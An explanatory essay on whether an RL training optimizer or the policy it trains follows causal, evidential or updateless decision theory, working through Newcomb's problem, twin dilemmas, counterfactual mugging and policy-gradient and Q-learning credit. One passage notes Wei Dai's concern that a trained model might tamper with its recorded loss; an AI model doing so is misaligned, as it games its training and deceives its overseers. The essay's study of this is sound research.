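# Whose decision theory is it? The training optimizer and the policy it trains

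## Two places to look for a decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given goals and beliefs ought to choose. The usual answer is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about how far an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the world when assigning those probabilities. The rival theories give the same advice except in a few odd cases, most of which involve a predictor or a copy of the agent.

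In machine learning, engineers mostly do not write down how a system should choose. They set up a training process that finds a way of behaving that scores well, and the resulting system then makes the choices. We can ask which decision theory the process fits and which one the system fits, and the answers may differ.

### A training run as two nested choices

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward earned in it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. The training optimizer, or outer loop, is the process that changes or selects policies according to how they score. The trained policy is the result of this process. It acts within an episode and may also learn during it by storing information in memory, while its weights (the numbers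 that training adjusts) stay fixed.

Training a chess program involves two nested choices. Over many games, an optimizer selects the program's weights, and within each game, the program with those weights selects moves. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, explains that reinforcement learning usually works on policies rather than single actions because the value of an action usually depends on how the agent will handle the situations that follow from it.

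### Three problems that divide the theories

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act on whose being chosen it would expect the best outcome. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the difference to a single term. Let s be some hidden state of the world, a the act, and U(s, a) the utility to expect from that act in that state. Then:

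- EDT: value of a = Σ P(s | a) · U(s, a)
- CDT: value of a = Σ P(s) · U(s, a)

Both sums run over the possible hidden states. Under EDT the act counts as evidence about the state, and under CDT it does not.

An updateless agent follows the policy that was best in expectation before it observed anything, even when an observation now makes the act look bad. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain that this requires the agent both to select a whole decision rule instead of an act and to stop conditioning on what it has seen. The agent can still evaluate the rule causally or evidentially.

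In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor that has been right in 99% of earlier cases has put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. For an EDT agent, taking one box is worth $990,000 in expectation and taking both is worth $11,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent takes both, because the contents are already settled and taking both brings $1,000 more whatever probability it gives to a full box. An updateless agent picks a rule, and since the prediction depends on the rule, it picks "take one box".

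In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself, with no communication. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives both players 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent treats the copy's probability of cooperating as a fixed p, so it values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, and it defects. An EDT agent expects its copy to match it, compares 2 with 1, and cooperates. Being updateless does not settle this case, because the players have observed nothing to set aside. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless agent that traces only physical causes still defects, because its rule does not cause its copy's rule.

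*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the problem of that name. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. It comes up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying neither causes anything good nor is evidence of anything good, so CDT and EDT agents keep the $100, while an updateless agent pays.

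| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | defect | refuse |
| EDT | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless, causal | one box | defect | pay |
| Updateless, evidential | one box | cooperate | pay |

When an agent chooses can matter as much as which decision theory it follows. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that will soon face a copy of itself and can rewrite its own code first. If it rewrites itself before the copy is made, the copy inherits the change. Cooperating then gets the agent 2, whereas defecting would get it 1, so by CDT's own standard it should stop following CDT. If it gets the chance only after the copy is made, it declines, because changing itself no longer changes the copy. Its preferences are the same in both cases. Similarly, someone who reasons causally about what sort of agent to build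 may well build one that does not reason causally.

A training optimizer is in roughly the same position as that builder, outside the episode. Whether it uses that position depends on the method. Under whole-policy selection, a training update compares complete policies, scoring each by how it does when predictors and copies respond to it. Under action-level credit, an update compares actions while holding fixed the policy that predictors and copies respond to.

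An optimizer has a definite measure of success. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well, and proposes judging a theory by what would happen if it were imposed on a whole population of agents. In training, the return defines good performance, but this leaves open which returns the method compares.

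### Fitting a theory and computing it

"The system follows EDT" can mean that its behaviour fits what EDT recommends, or that it computes the expected utility conditional on each act and picks the act with the highest. A program consisting of the one instruction "take only the closed box" fits both EDT and updateless choice in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't perform the computation that either theory describes.

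An older version of this distinction appears in the philosophy of economics. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, which treats an agent's probabilities and utilities as psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, which treats them only as representations of its preferences. Okasha prefers the mentalistic reading for describing agents but argues that normative work needs the behaviouristic one.

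An optimizer can fit a decision theory without computing it. It does arithmetic on returns and weights, and that arithmetic need not include a probability that the closed box is full. Yet a process that keeps whichever policy earned the most in Newcomb's problem will keep one-boxers, just as if it had calculated evidential expected utility. Similarly, natural selection does not reason, though some of the animals it produced do, and people often talk as if it did. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, an essay review, mentions the habit of describing "mother nature" as "choosing" the best traits, and of describing animals in terms of their interests and strategies.

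The matter is less clear in advance with a trained policy. A small network may just put a high probability on one action, while a language model may write out an argument about what its copy will do and then act on the conclusion.

Oesterheld has already described how a single system can contain two decision theories. In his analysis, an agent tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it, and the overseer bases that score on an estimate of how well things have gone. The agent needs a decision theory to choose its actions, and the overseer needs one to make its estimate. Which theory shapes the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's theory determines the choice if the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made, while the overseer's theory determines it if the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. Oesterheld assumes the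 agent has already formed its picture of the world and leaves the learning process aside, so the analysis does not cover an optimizer that is still shaping the policy. Still, it suggests that the question of which level's decision theory determines behaviour may have answers only for particular arrangements.

### Why the difference rarely shows

Most reinforcement learning happens in settings where the two formulas above coincide. Everitt and colleagues observe that in chess, Go or a video game, the agent influences the environment only through its actions, and the environment contains no other information about the agent. The agent's choice of action is therefore no evidence about the hidden state beyond what it has already observed, so P(s | a) equals P(s).

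Choosing a policy in advance is also equivalent to choosing well at each step. Suppose a policy has the highest possible expected return and reaches a point h with probability P(h), but another action at h would raise the expected return from there by d. Switching to that action only at h would not change the chance of reaching h, which depends on what happened earlier, or affect episodes that never pass through h. The policy's expected return would therefore rise by P(h) × d, which is impossible if it was already the highest. So the best policy is also best at every point it reaches.

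(The argument does need a policy that can tell its situations apart. An agent that passes the same junction twice and cannot remember the first time may find that the best plan and the best act differ, even with no predictor around.)

Counterfactual mugging shows where the argument fails. Let h be the point at which the coin has come up tails and Omega asks for money. Refusing saves $100 there, and since h has probability ½, this should add $50 to the policy's expected return. But what the agent would do at h also affects the episodes in which the coin comes up heads and h never happens. The policy loses $10,000 in those episodes, which also have probability ½, so its expected return falls by $4,950 overall.

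An environment of this kind is policy-dependent: its rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on its actual action. The literature also says Newcomblike. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, model such environments by letting both the rewards and the transitions between states vary with the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability with which the policy takes one box. Taking one box then pays 10p on average and taking both pays 5 + 10p. The second action is ahead by 5 whatever p is. The expected return of the whole policy, however, is

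p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p = 1, that is, when the policy always takes one box. Action-level credit compares 10p with 5 + 10p and favours taking both. The ordinary policy-gradient update, which raises the probability of actions that high returns followed, turns out to do this, and learners that estimate the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy (one whose chosen actions are all still best once one takes for granted that one follows it), which here means taking both boxes. Whole-policy selection compares 5 + 5p across different values of p and favours taking one.

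Much depends on what the predictor reads. Bell and colleagues note that if it forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee, the problem can be modelled as an ordinary environment in which each act has its own average reward. A learner that receives only acts and rewards will find that one-boxing earns a higher average reward. A causal decision theorist would object that the box was already full or empty before the agent chose, but nothing in the learner's data reflects this.

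### Cars that other drivers cut off

None of this requires a being like Omega. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose makers let it choose at random, each day, between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day. The careful style presumably does better, since having fewer accidents outweighs slower journeys. But if many careful cars are put on the road, drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The daily experiment compared the styles while other drivers' expectations stayed fixed, but those expectations change in deployment.

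There is some evidence that this happens. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases of human drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo self-driving car with 3,172 cases of human drivers cutting in ahead of another human. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human driver, and a difference of similar size remained among cars travelling at similar speeds. They suggest that drivers may be deliberately exploiting a car that yields, or may have come to feel, without thinking about it, that a car which brakes so reliably is safe to pull in front of. Either would make the environment policy-dependent, because drivers would be responding to how the car generally drives.

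The effect is probably uneven. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% of cases against 14.4%). *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* reports that aggressive drivers took advantage of automated vehicles more than of human-driven ones, but that drivers overall did not. Still, some people are open about taking advantage. One woman in Austin told her TikTok followers that she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs because she knows they will stop, according to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*.

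Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. In KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that the early cars always let the other driver go at a four-way stop. Whatever the merits of yielding at any one junction, the company has deliberately revised the policy to make the cars "confidently assertive", on the grounds that cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic.

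Some remedies for bullying don't depend on reputation. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) describes a controller that, in simulation, speeds up when another car tries to cut in, and the other driver sees this and backs off. The acceleration itself makes the other driver back off, so a causal reasoner controlling the car has enough reason to speed up.

In a policy-dependent environment, then, the optimizer may work by whole-policy selection or by action-level credit, and the trained policy may or may not reason causally when it acts, which allows four combinations:

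- Whole-policy selection with a non-causal policy: a tournament in which every contestant plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copies could favour one that works out that its copy will do as it does, and cooperates.
- Whole-policy selection with a causal policy: selection for short journeys among drivers who know a car's habits could favour a car that holds its place because its planner attaches a high cost to losing it, although the planner considers only the physical effects of braking.
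- Action-level credit with a causal policy: after reinforcement learning against copies of itself, the language model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*.
- Action-level credit with a non-causal policy: at the first step of that same training, a sample of Kimi's reasoning still ended in cooperation, on the ground that an identical copy would choose the same, although the updates were set to make such reasoning rarer.

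## What a policy-gradient update gives credit for

After each batch of episodes, a policy-gradient method estimates which change to the weights would raise the expected return fastest and moves the weights a little in that direction. In a policy-dependent environment, changing the weights affects the return both by changing how the agent acts and by changing how predictors and copies respond. The standard update measures only the effect of the agent's own actions. A few lines of algebra show why, and what a trainer would have to change for the update to measure both.

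### Two slopes

Take a problem with two possible actions. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the action we are interested in (one-boxing, cooperating or paying), and let q be the probability that the predictor or copy responds to. Write the expected return as U(p, q). During training the predictor or copy responds to the policy that is acting, so q equals p, and a change to the weights moves both together:

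full slope = ∂U/∂p + ∂U/∂q

The action slope, ∂U/∂p, is the rate at which the return rises with the agent's own probability while the response stays fixed. The response slope, ∂U/∂q, is the rate at which the return rises with the probability to which others respond.

In the version of Newcomb's problem from Bell and colleagues, writing q for the probability that the predictor responds to gives

U = p × 10q + (1 − p) × (5 + 10q) = 10q + 5(1 − p).

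The action slope is −5, the response slope is +10, and the full slope is +5. Suppose an update lowers p by 0.1. If the predictor did not react, the return would rise by 0.5, because the agent would collect the visible money more often. But the predictor now fills the closed box less often, which lowers the return by 1, so the net change is a fall of 0.5.

### What the estimator measures

The optimizer has no formula for U, so it has to estimate a slope from samples. The simplest method is REINFORCE, which Van Roy (2025) sets out in *Policy Gradient Methods*. In each run the agent samples an action a and receives a return R, and the optimizer computes

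R × (slope of log π(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to a. The logarithm corrects for the fact that the agent samples common actions more often than rare ones. If we measure slopes with respect to p, the slope of log π(a) is 1/p for the action we are interested in and −1/(1 − p) for the alternative. (In a neural network, p is itself a function of the weights. This multiplies everything below by a common factor for each weight, so it affects the size of the steps but not whether they raise or lower p.)

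Now suppose that the predictor or copy draws its own sample from the policy, independently of the agent's draw. Let R₁(q) be the average return after the action and R₀(q) the average return after the alternative. Over many runs, the average update is

p × R₁(q) × 1/p − (1 − p) × R₀(q) × 1/(1 − p) = R₁(q) − R₀(q).

The expected return is U(p, q) = p × R₁(q) + (1 − p) × R₀(q), and its slope in p with q held fixed is also R₁(q) − R₀(q). So the estimator recovers exactly the action slope and none of the response slope.

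Because of this independence, q is the same for both actions, so the closed box contributes 10q on average whichever action the agent samples. A contribution c that doesn't depend on the sampled action adds c × (p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)) = 0 to the average update.

Practitioners use this fact when they subtract a baseline from the return, usually the expected return from the current state, to make the gradient estimate less noisy. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) notes that this does not bias the gradient as long as the baseline is a function of the state. In Newcomb's problem, the money in the closed box acts like a baseline. Runs with a full box earn higher returns, but they strengthen one-boxing and two-boxing equally, so on average the money has no effect on the policy.

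We can check this by counting cases at p = ½, where the four combinations of samples are equally likely:

| Agent's sample | Predictor's sample | Return | Slope of log π(a) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 10 | +2 | +20 |
| one box | both boxes | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| both boxes | one box | 15 | −2 | −30 |
| both boxes | both boxes | 5 | −2 | −10 |

The products average −5, so the update makes one-boxing less likely, even though a policy that one-boxes more often earns more.

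Standard treatments openly assume that the policy's parameters do not affect how the environment responds to actions. Van Roy introduces REINFORCE for problems in which each action has a fixed distribution of rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the derivation treats everything except the policy as constant. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain the policy's parameters, which lets an agent learn from samples without a model of the world. In a policy-dependent environment, the parameters do affect those terms, so the algorithm still runs but no longer follows the gradient of the expected return.

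### The twin dilemma and counterfactual mugging

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* uses payoffs of 1 each for two cooperators, 0 each for two defectors, and 2 for a lone defector, whose cooperating partner loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its copy with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is U = 2q − p. (Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs add 1 to this expression, which leaves the slopes unchanged.) The update follows the slope in p with q held fixed, which is −1, so it trains the agent to defect, even though the copy would cooperate more whenever the agent did and the return would rise at a rate of +1.

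*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes counterfactual mugging with a prize of 10 on heads and a payment of 1 on tails, so with a fair coin U = 5q − ½p. The update omits the response slope more obviously in this problem. When the coin comes up heads, the agent does nothing, so there is no sampled action whose log-probability the return of 10 could multiply. The update comes entirely from the tails episodes, where paying costs 1.

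| | U(p, q) | Action slope (what the update follows) | Response slope | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 10q + 5(1 − p) | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | 2q − p | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 5q − ½p | −½ | +5 | +4½ |

In all three problems the update moves the policy towards what CDT recommends.

But the two slopes don't always conflict. Bell and colleagues also study Death in Damascus, in which you choose between two cities and Death goes to the one where he predicts you will be. If surviving is worth 10 and Death predicts by sampling from your policy, U = 10 × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]. When q equals p, the action slope and the response slope are both 10(1 − 2p). The standard update then follows half the full slope, so it always has the right sign and leads to the best available policy, a fair coin toss between the cities. More generally, the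 slopes match whenever swapping the agent's sample with the predictor's leaves the agent's payoff unchanged. Policy dependence is harmful when the agent benefits both from others expecting one action and from taking a different one.

### Where the update comes to rest

An update that follows the action slope can settle only where that slope is zero, or at p = 0 or p = 1 if the slope points outwards there. In Newcomb's problem the action slope is −5 everywhere, so p falls towards 0. Training therefore approaches a policy that always two-boxes, which has an expected return of 5, although always one-boxing has an expected return of 10.

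Researchers study the same gap under the name performative reinforcement learning, usually with recommender systems or traffic in mind. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two goals. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment it brings about, which decision theorists call being ratifiable. A performatively optimal policy gets the most reward once the environment has responded to it. In a small example from the paper, always playing one action is stable, but playing the other action a quarter of the time can get more reward.

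Ordinary policy gradients lead towards performative stability. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) proves this for games in which a single shared function tracks every agent's incentives. When each agent follows its own policy gradient, the agents approach a performatively stable equilibrium, up to an error term.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) defines a local form of stability, which for a single policy is a condition on the action slope. It compares the current policy with nearby alternatives in the environment that the current policy induces, and gives the alternatives no credit for the environments they would induce themselves. Mandal shows that a simple learning rule reaches local stability however abruptly the environment responds, provided that the mixture of all the policies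 it passed through is judged, not just the last one. But local stability is a weak property. In one of the paper's examples, a policy passes the local test exactly, yet for every possible mixture some other policy would do clearly better in the same induced environments. So the action slope can mislead an optimizer about distant policies even when the environment's response is held fixed.

### Demski's stop-gradients

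Demski described the split between the slopes in a 2019 essay, *Partial Agency*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given the strategies of the others. Demski points out that a player's strategy affects that player's own payoff through a causal channel, because the player's actions have effects, and through an "acausal" channel, because the other players know the strategy and adjust to it. The equilibrium calculation maximises over only the causal channel. The name "stop-gradient" comes from neural network software, where a programmer can mark a quantity to be treated as constant when computing slopes. In U(p, q), that quantity would be q.

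A policy-gradient method gives this result without an explicit stop-gradient, because the response reaches the optimizer only as a number in the return. That number doesn't show how the response would have changed if the weights had been different.

Demski connects the idea to myopia, the tendency to optimise each round by itself. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who goes straight more often than would be best in a single round can do well, because opponents who know this will swerve. A learner that follows only the causal channel gives up that advantage.

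The essay also applies the idea to supervised learning, in which a network learns to match given answers. Suppose a slightly worse answer to one question would make the next question much easier. The easier question corresponds to the full box in Newcomb's problem. Training on it strengthens whatever parts of the network answer it well, not specifically the part that made it easy. Training on the earlier question, meanwhile, weakens the part that gave the worse answer. Demski thinks a network could still learn the manipulation if the same part happened to give the worse answer and answer the easier question well, but expects this to be fragile, since other parts can be strengthened by the easier question without being weakened by the earlier one.

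Demski tentatively concludes from such cases that selection processes encourage "partial agency" by default, and says that no known learning setup encourages full agency. The derivation above supports this for policy gradients with independent samples. It also suggests that the default is less fundamental than the essay implies, because fairly small changes to the samples, or to which of them get credit, restore the response slope.

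The argument is about what training rewards and doesn't settle what the trained policy will want. Wei Dai objected in a comment on Demski's essay that supervised learning could produce a model that aims at a low recorded loss, and that such a model might tamper with the record if it became capable enough. Demski had already granted a similar point in the essay, that an optimizer's indifference to a channel doesn't make the resulting agent indifferent to it.

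### Getting the response slope back

One remedy is to make the predictor's sample the same as the agent's. Programs draw random numbers from a seed, so a predictor that runs the policy with the agent's seed will get the agent's actual choice. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing then always returns 10 and two-boxing 5, so the standard update averages 10 − 5 = +5, which is the full slope. In the twin dilemma, copies that share a seed get 1 when they cooperate and 0 when they defect, so the update averages +1, again the full slope.

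A shared seed does not help with counterfactual mugging. The agent acts only on tails and the predictor runs the policy only on heads, so no episode contains two samples to link, and the update stays at −½. A policy trained with a shared seed would take one box, cooperate and refuse to pay, which is what EDT recommends. Sharing a seed can also change the problem. In Death in Damascus, an agent that tosses a coin normally survives half the time, but if Death has the seed, the agent dies under every policy.

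Another remedy is to give credit for every sample drawn from the policy, including those that a predictor or copy drew. The optimizer then computes

R × (slope of log π(a) + slope of log π(b)),

where b is the other sample. Because the joint probability of the two samples is π(a) × π(b), this expression averages to the full slope. In the table of four cases for Newcomb's problem, the products become +40, 0, 0 and −20, with an average of +5. Counterfactual mugging works too. On heads, the predictor runs the policy to find out whether it would pay, and if the sampled answer is yes, the return of 10 now strengthens paying. This contributes +5, for a total of +4½. The trained policy would one-box, cooperate and pay, as an updateless agent that reasons evidentially would. The trainer does need a record of the predictor's samples, which exists only if the predictor works by running the policy and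 the trainer can see inside it.

When the other player is a copy with its own payoff, rewarding each player with the team's total has the same average effect. In the twin dilemma, the total is (2q − p) + (2p − q) = p + q, which has a slope of +1 in p. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* suggests a team reward for this purpose and guesses that AI companies already use one when they train groups of subagents. This method doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, which has no second payoff to add.

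If the predictor does not draw samples, the trainer can try to differentiate through the environment. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) extends the usual policy-gradient theorem to environments that depend on the policy. The gradient keeps its usual term and gains two more, one for how the weights change the rewards and one for how they change the probabilities of moving between states. In Newcomb's problem, the slope of the average reward is 10 for either action. Adding this to the usual term of −5 gives a gradient of +5.

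The term for state changes has to weight each change of state by the return that followed. The theorem as printed instead uses the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average in its state. The advantage is the same whichever state comes next, so, like a baseline, it would make the whole term average to zero. The algorithm avoids this because it estimates the advantage from the sampled return.

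Basu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank that approves loans by credit score. The bank gains when a borrower repays and loses when one defaults, and its approval rate gradually shifts the average score of future applicants. If the bank optimises for today's applicants, it settles on a different rule and gets a different average utility than if it takes the shift into account.

They also test their algorithm in a gridworld, a simple simulated maze, over 20 random seeds and 1,000 training steps. Its return rose from about 0 to about 18, or to about 11 when they added a bonus for randomness. Of two existing methods that aim for stability, one stayed near 0 and the other made no notable progress. This is good evidence that the missing terms can matter, but it comes from only one kind of environment, which they describe as the only benchmark currently available. Their theoretical guarantee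 is much weaker than the experimental result, because it allows a shortfall on the order of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the method discounts each later reward, and the largest possible return is of the same order.

This approach requires the slope of the environment's response, which most trainers do not have. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) estimates the slope by fitting a model, such as a neural network, of how people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The result depends on how good that model is.

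Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, don't use such a model. They shift the policy slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, let the environment respond to each version, and compare the returns. In Newcomb's problem, a policy with p = 0.51 earns 7.55 and one with p = 0.49 earns 7.45, so the estimated gradient is 0.10 / 0.02 = +5. This is whole-policy selection on a very small scale, and evolution strategies apply a similar idea to a network's weights.

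This approach needs many trials. In Chen and Huang's analysis, halving the permitted error requires roughly sixteen times as many policy evaluations. Their guarantee of reaching the best policy also requires a bonus for randomness large enough to outweigh the environment's sensitivity to the policy. With a predictor as responsive as Newcomb's, the bonus would have to be large, and the policy that is best with the bonus may then be quite far from the one that earns the most money.

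### Crediting an action with the whole episode

Casper proposes a simpler change, in which a policy gradient credits each action with the reward of the entire episode, including rewards that came before the action. Most methods credit an action only with later rewards. Casper argues that this teaches "updateful" behaviour, because the agent's past is already settled by the time rewards start to count, and that crediting the whole episode would teach a form of updateless behaviour, because it would optimise the policy as a whole.

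In ordinary environments, this change makes no difference on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the version with the full return as correct but inefficient. An action cannot affect a reward the agent has already received, so the earlier reward behaves like a baseline and adds only noise.

In one policy-dependent environment, a predictor gives the agent 10 at the start if it expects the agent to hand over 1 later. The agent then chooses whether to hand over the 1, without seeing whether it received the 10. The expected return is U = 10q − p, where p is the probability that the agent hands over the 1 and q is the probability that the predictor expects it to. The action slope is therefore −1, and the full slope is +9 if q equals p. An update that credits an action only with the rewards that come after it follows the slope of −1.

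Suppose first that the predictor draws its own sample from the policy. At p = ½ there are four equally likely cases. Depending on the prediction, the whole episode returns 9 or −1 if the agent pays, and 10 or 0 if it refuses. Multiplying these returns by the slopes, +2 for paying and −2 for refusing, gives +18, −2, −20 and 0, which average −1. Including the earlier reward changes only the noise, because that reward depended on the probability of paying, which was the same whether or not the agent then paid.

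If the predictor instead foresees the agent's actual choice, for example through a shared seed, the episode returns 9 when the agent pays and 0 when it refuses. The update averages +9, which is the full slope, and Casper's claim holds because the two samples are linked. Crediting the whole episode lets the update use that link when the reward comes before the action. However, a baseline that accounted for the early reward would subtract it and remove the credit.

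In counterfactual mugging, crediting each action with the whole episode's return fails to reinforce paying, even with a shared seed. The return of 10 comes in episodes where the coin lands heads, and the agent takes no action in those episodes that could receive credit. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to produce updateless behaviour, since paying in this problem is what distinguishes updateless agents.

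Casper claims that learning only from what actually happened pushes an agent towards EDT, while learning also from what would have happened under other actions pushes it towards CDT. REINFORCE is a counterexample because it learns only from actual returns but still trains the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem with independent samples.

The claim is more plausible for a learner that pools experience from different policies. Suppose half the runs come from a policy that one-boxes 90% of the time and half from one that one-boxes 10% of the time. Across all the runs, one-boxing earns an average of 8.2 and two-boxing earns 6.8, because most of the one-boxing happened under the policy with the fuller box. Within each policy's runs, two-boxing still earns 5 more. A learner that compared only the pooled averages would favour one-boxing. A policy-gradient update that computes each run's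 log-probability under the policy that produced it would still follow an average slope of −5.

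## Learners that estimate the value of actions

Value-based methods estimate the return each action leads to and use those estimates to choose actions, rather than adjusting the probabilities of actions directly as policy gradients do. The standard example is Q-learning. In Newcomb's problem, Q-learning usually ends up taking both boxes, as a policy gradient does, but the exceptions help explain why some researchers expect value-based learners to follow EDT.

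### What Q-learning stores

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This number estimates the return the agent will get if it takes a in s and then carries on as usual. After each step the agent revises the entry for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here r is the reward, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and γ discounts later rewards. Newcomb's problem ends after one choice, so the last term is zero and each entry becomes a running average of the rewards that followed that action.

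The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions from the table. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another one. A softmax agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's entry and β is the temperature. It chooses almost at random when β is high and nearly always takes the action with the highest entry when β is low. Both kinds of agent usually explore less as training goes on.

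The table has no entry for the policy, even though the rewards in a policy-dependent environment vary with it. Bell and colleagues call their model of such an environment a Newcomblike decision process. The model defines what an action would earn under the current policy, even if the policy never takes that action. Most of their results assume that the environment responds continuously to the policy. They think this is realistic even when a predictor has the agent's source code, because the predictor may have to estimate the action probabilities by running the code many times.

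In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p earns 10p on average from one-boxing and 5 + 10p from two-boxing. Suppose a softmax agent starts at p = 0.5. Its value estimates for one-boxing and two-boxing approach 5 and 10, so it two-boxes more often. The true averages fall to 2 and 7 when p reaches 0.2, and approach 0 and 5 as p nears 0. Both estimates fall as the agent learns, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 higher.

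Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy in ordinary environments. That guarantee relies on the Bellman equation, which implies that no single action can beat the best policy's own choice. This fails in Newcomb's problem, where the best policy always one-boxes and earns 10, but two-boxing once under that policy would earn 15.

### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues need two assumptions to prove that a value learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. The learner must become greedy, eventually taking only the actions with the highest entries, and its entries must become accurate if its policy converges. Q-learning and its common variants meet the second assumption if they try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates.

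To prove this, suppose the policy settles on some π. The environment then settles too, and the entries approach the true value of each action under π. If π took an action that was worse than another, that action's entry would eventually be the lower of the two. The greedy learner would then stop taking it, so the policy would not have settled on π.

In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only policy that passes this test. Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a ratifiable policy, but it may have several, and some may be worse than others. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game against an opponent who samples from the agent's own policy. Both players get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable. Always choosing b is too, because b is the better reply to an opponent who always plays b. Choosing a one third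 of the time is also ratifiable, since each action then has an expected payoff of ⅔.

Some philosophers, known as ratificationists, hold that rationality requires ratifiability. They distinguish a decision from the act it selects, and usually need some account of causation to do so. A reinforcement learner already contains this distinction, because the policy can serve as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

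A weaker result holds for learners that stop exploring. Their entries need to be accurate only for the actions they keep taking, so the result guarantees only that those actions are equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that one-boxes from the start and never tries the alternative can go on one-boxing forever, because it never finds out about the 15.

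Even this weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In another of the paper's examples, both actions lose reward as the policy moves away from an even mixture, and the first action always earns 1 more reward than the second. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time. No value learner of this kind can settle on that policy, because it mixes two actions that are not equally good.

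### Learners that do not settle

Some learners never converge to a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is a fair coin toss between the two cities, but an ε-greedy agent always favours one of them, so it can't converge as its exploration fades.

A softmax agent can mix actions, and in simpler problems it often finds the right mixture if its temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo still earns a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Softmax agents reliably found this policy when their temperature fell slowly.

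But slow cooling is not always enough. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action environment, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. When a softmax agent gets close to this mixture, its own updates push it away, and they prove that it almost surely never converges. They suspect the same is true in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent has the agent's own action probabilities and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. In five simulated runs, ε-greedy agents cycled between the actions, and the cycles kept getting longer.

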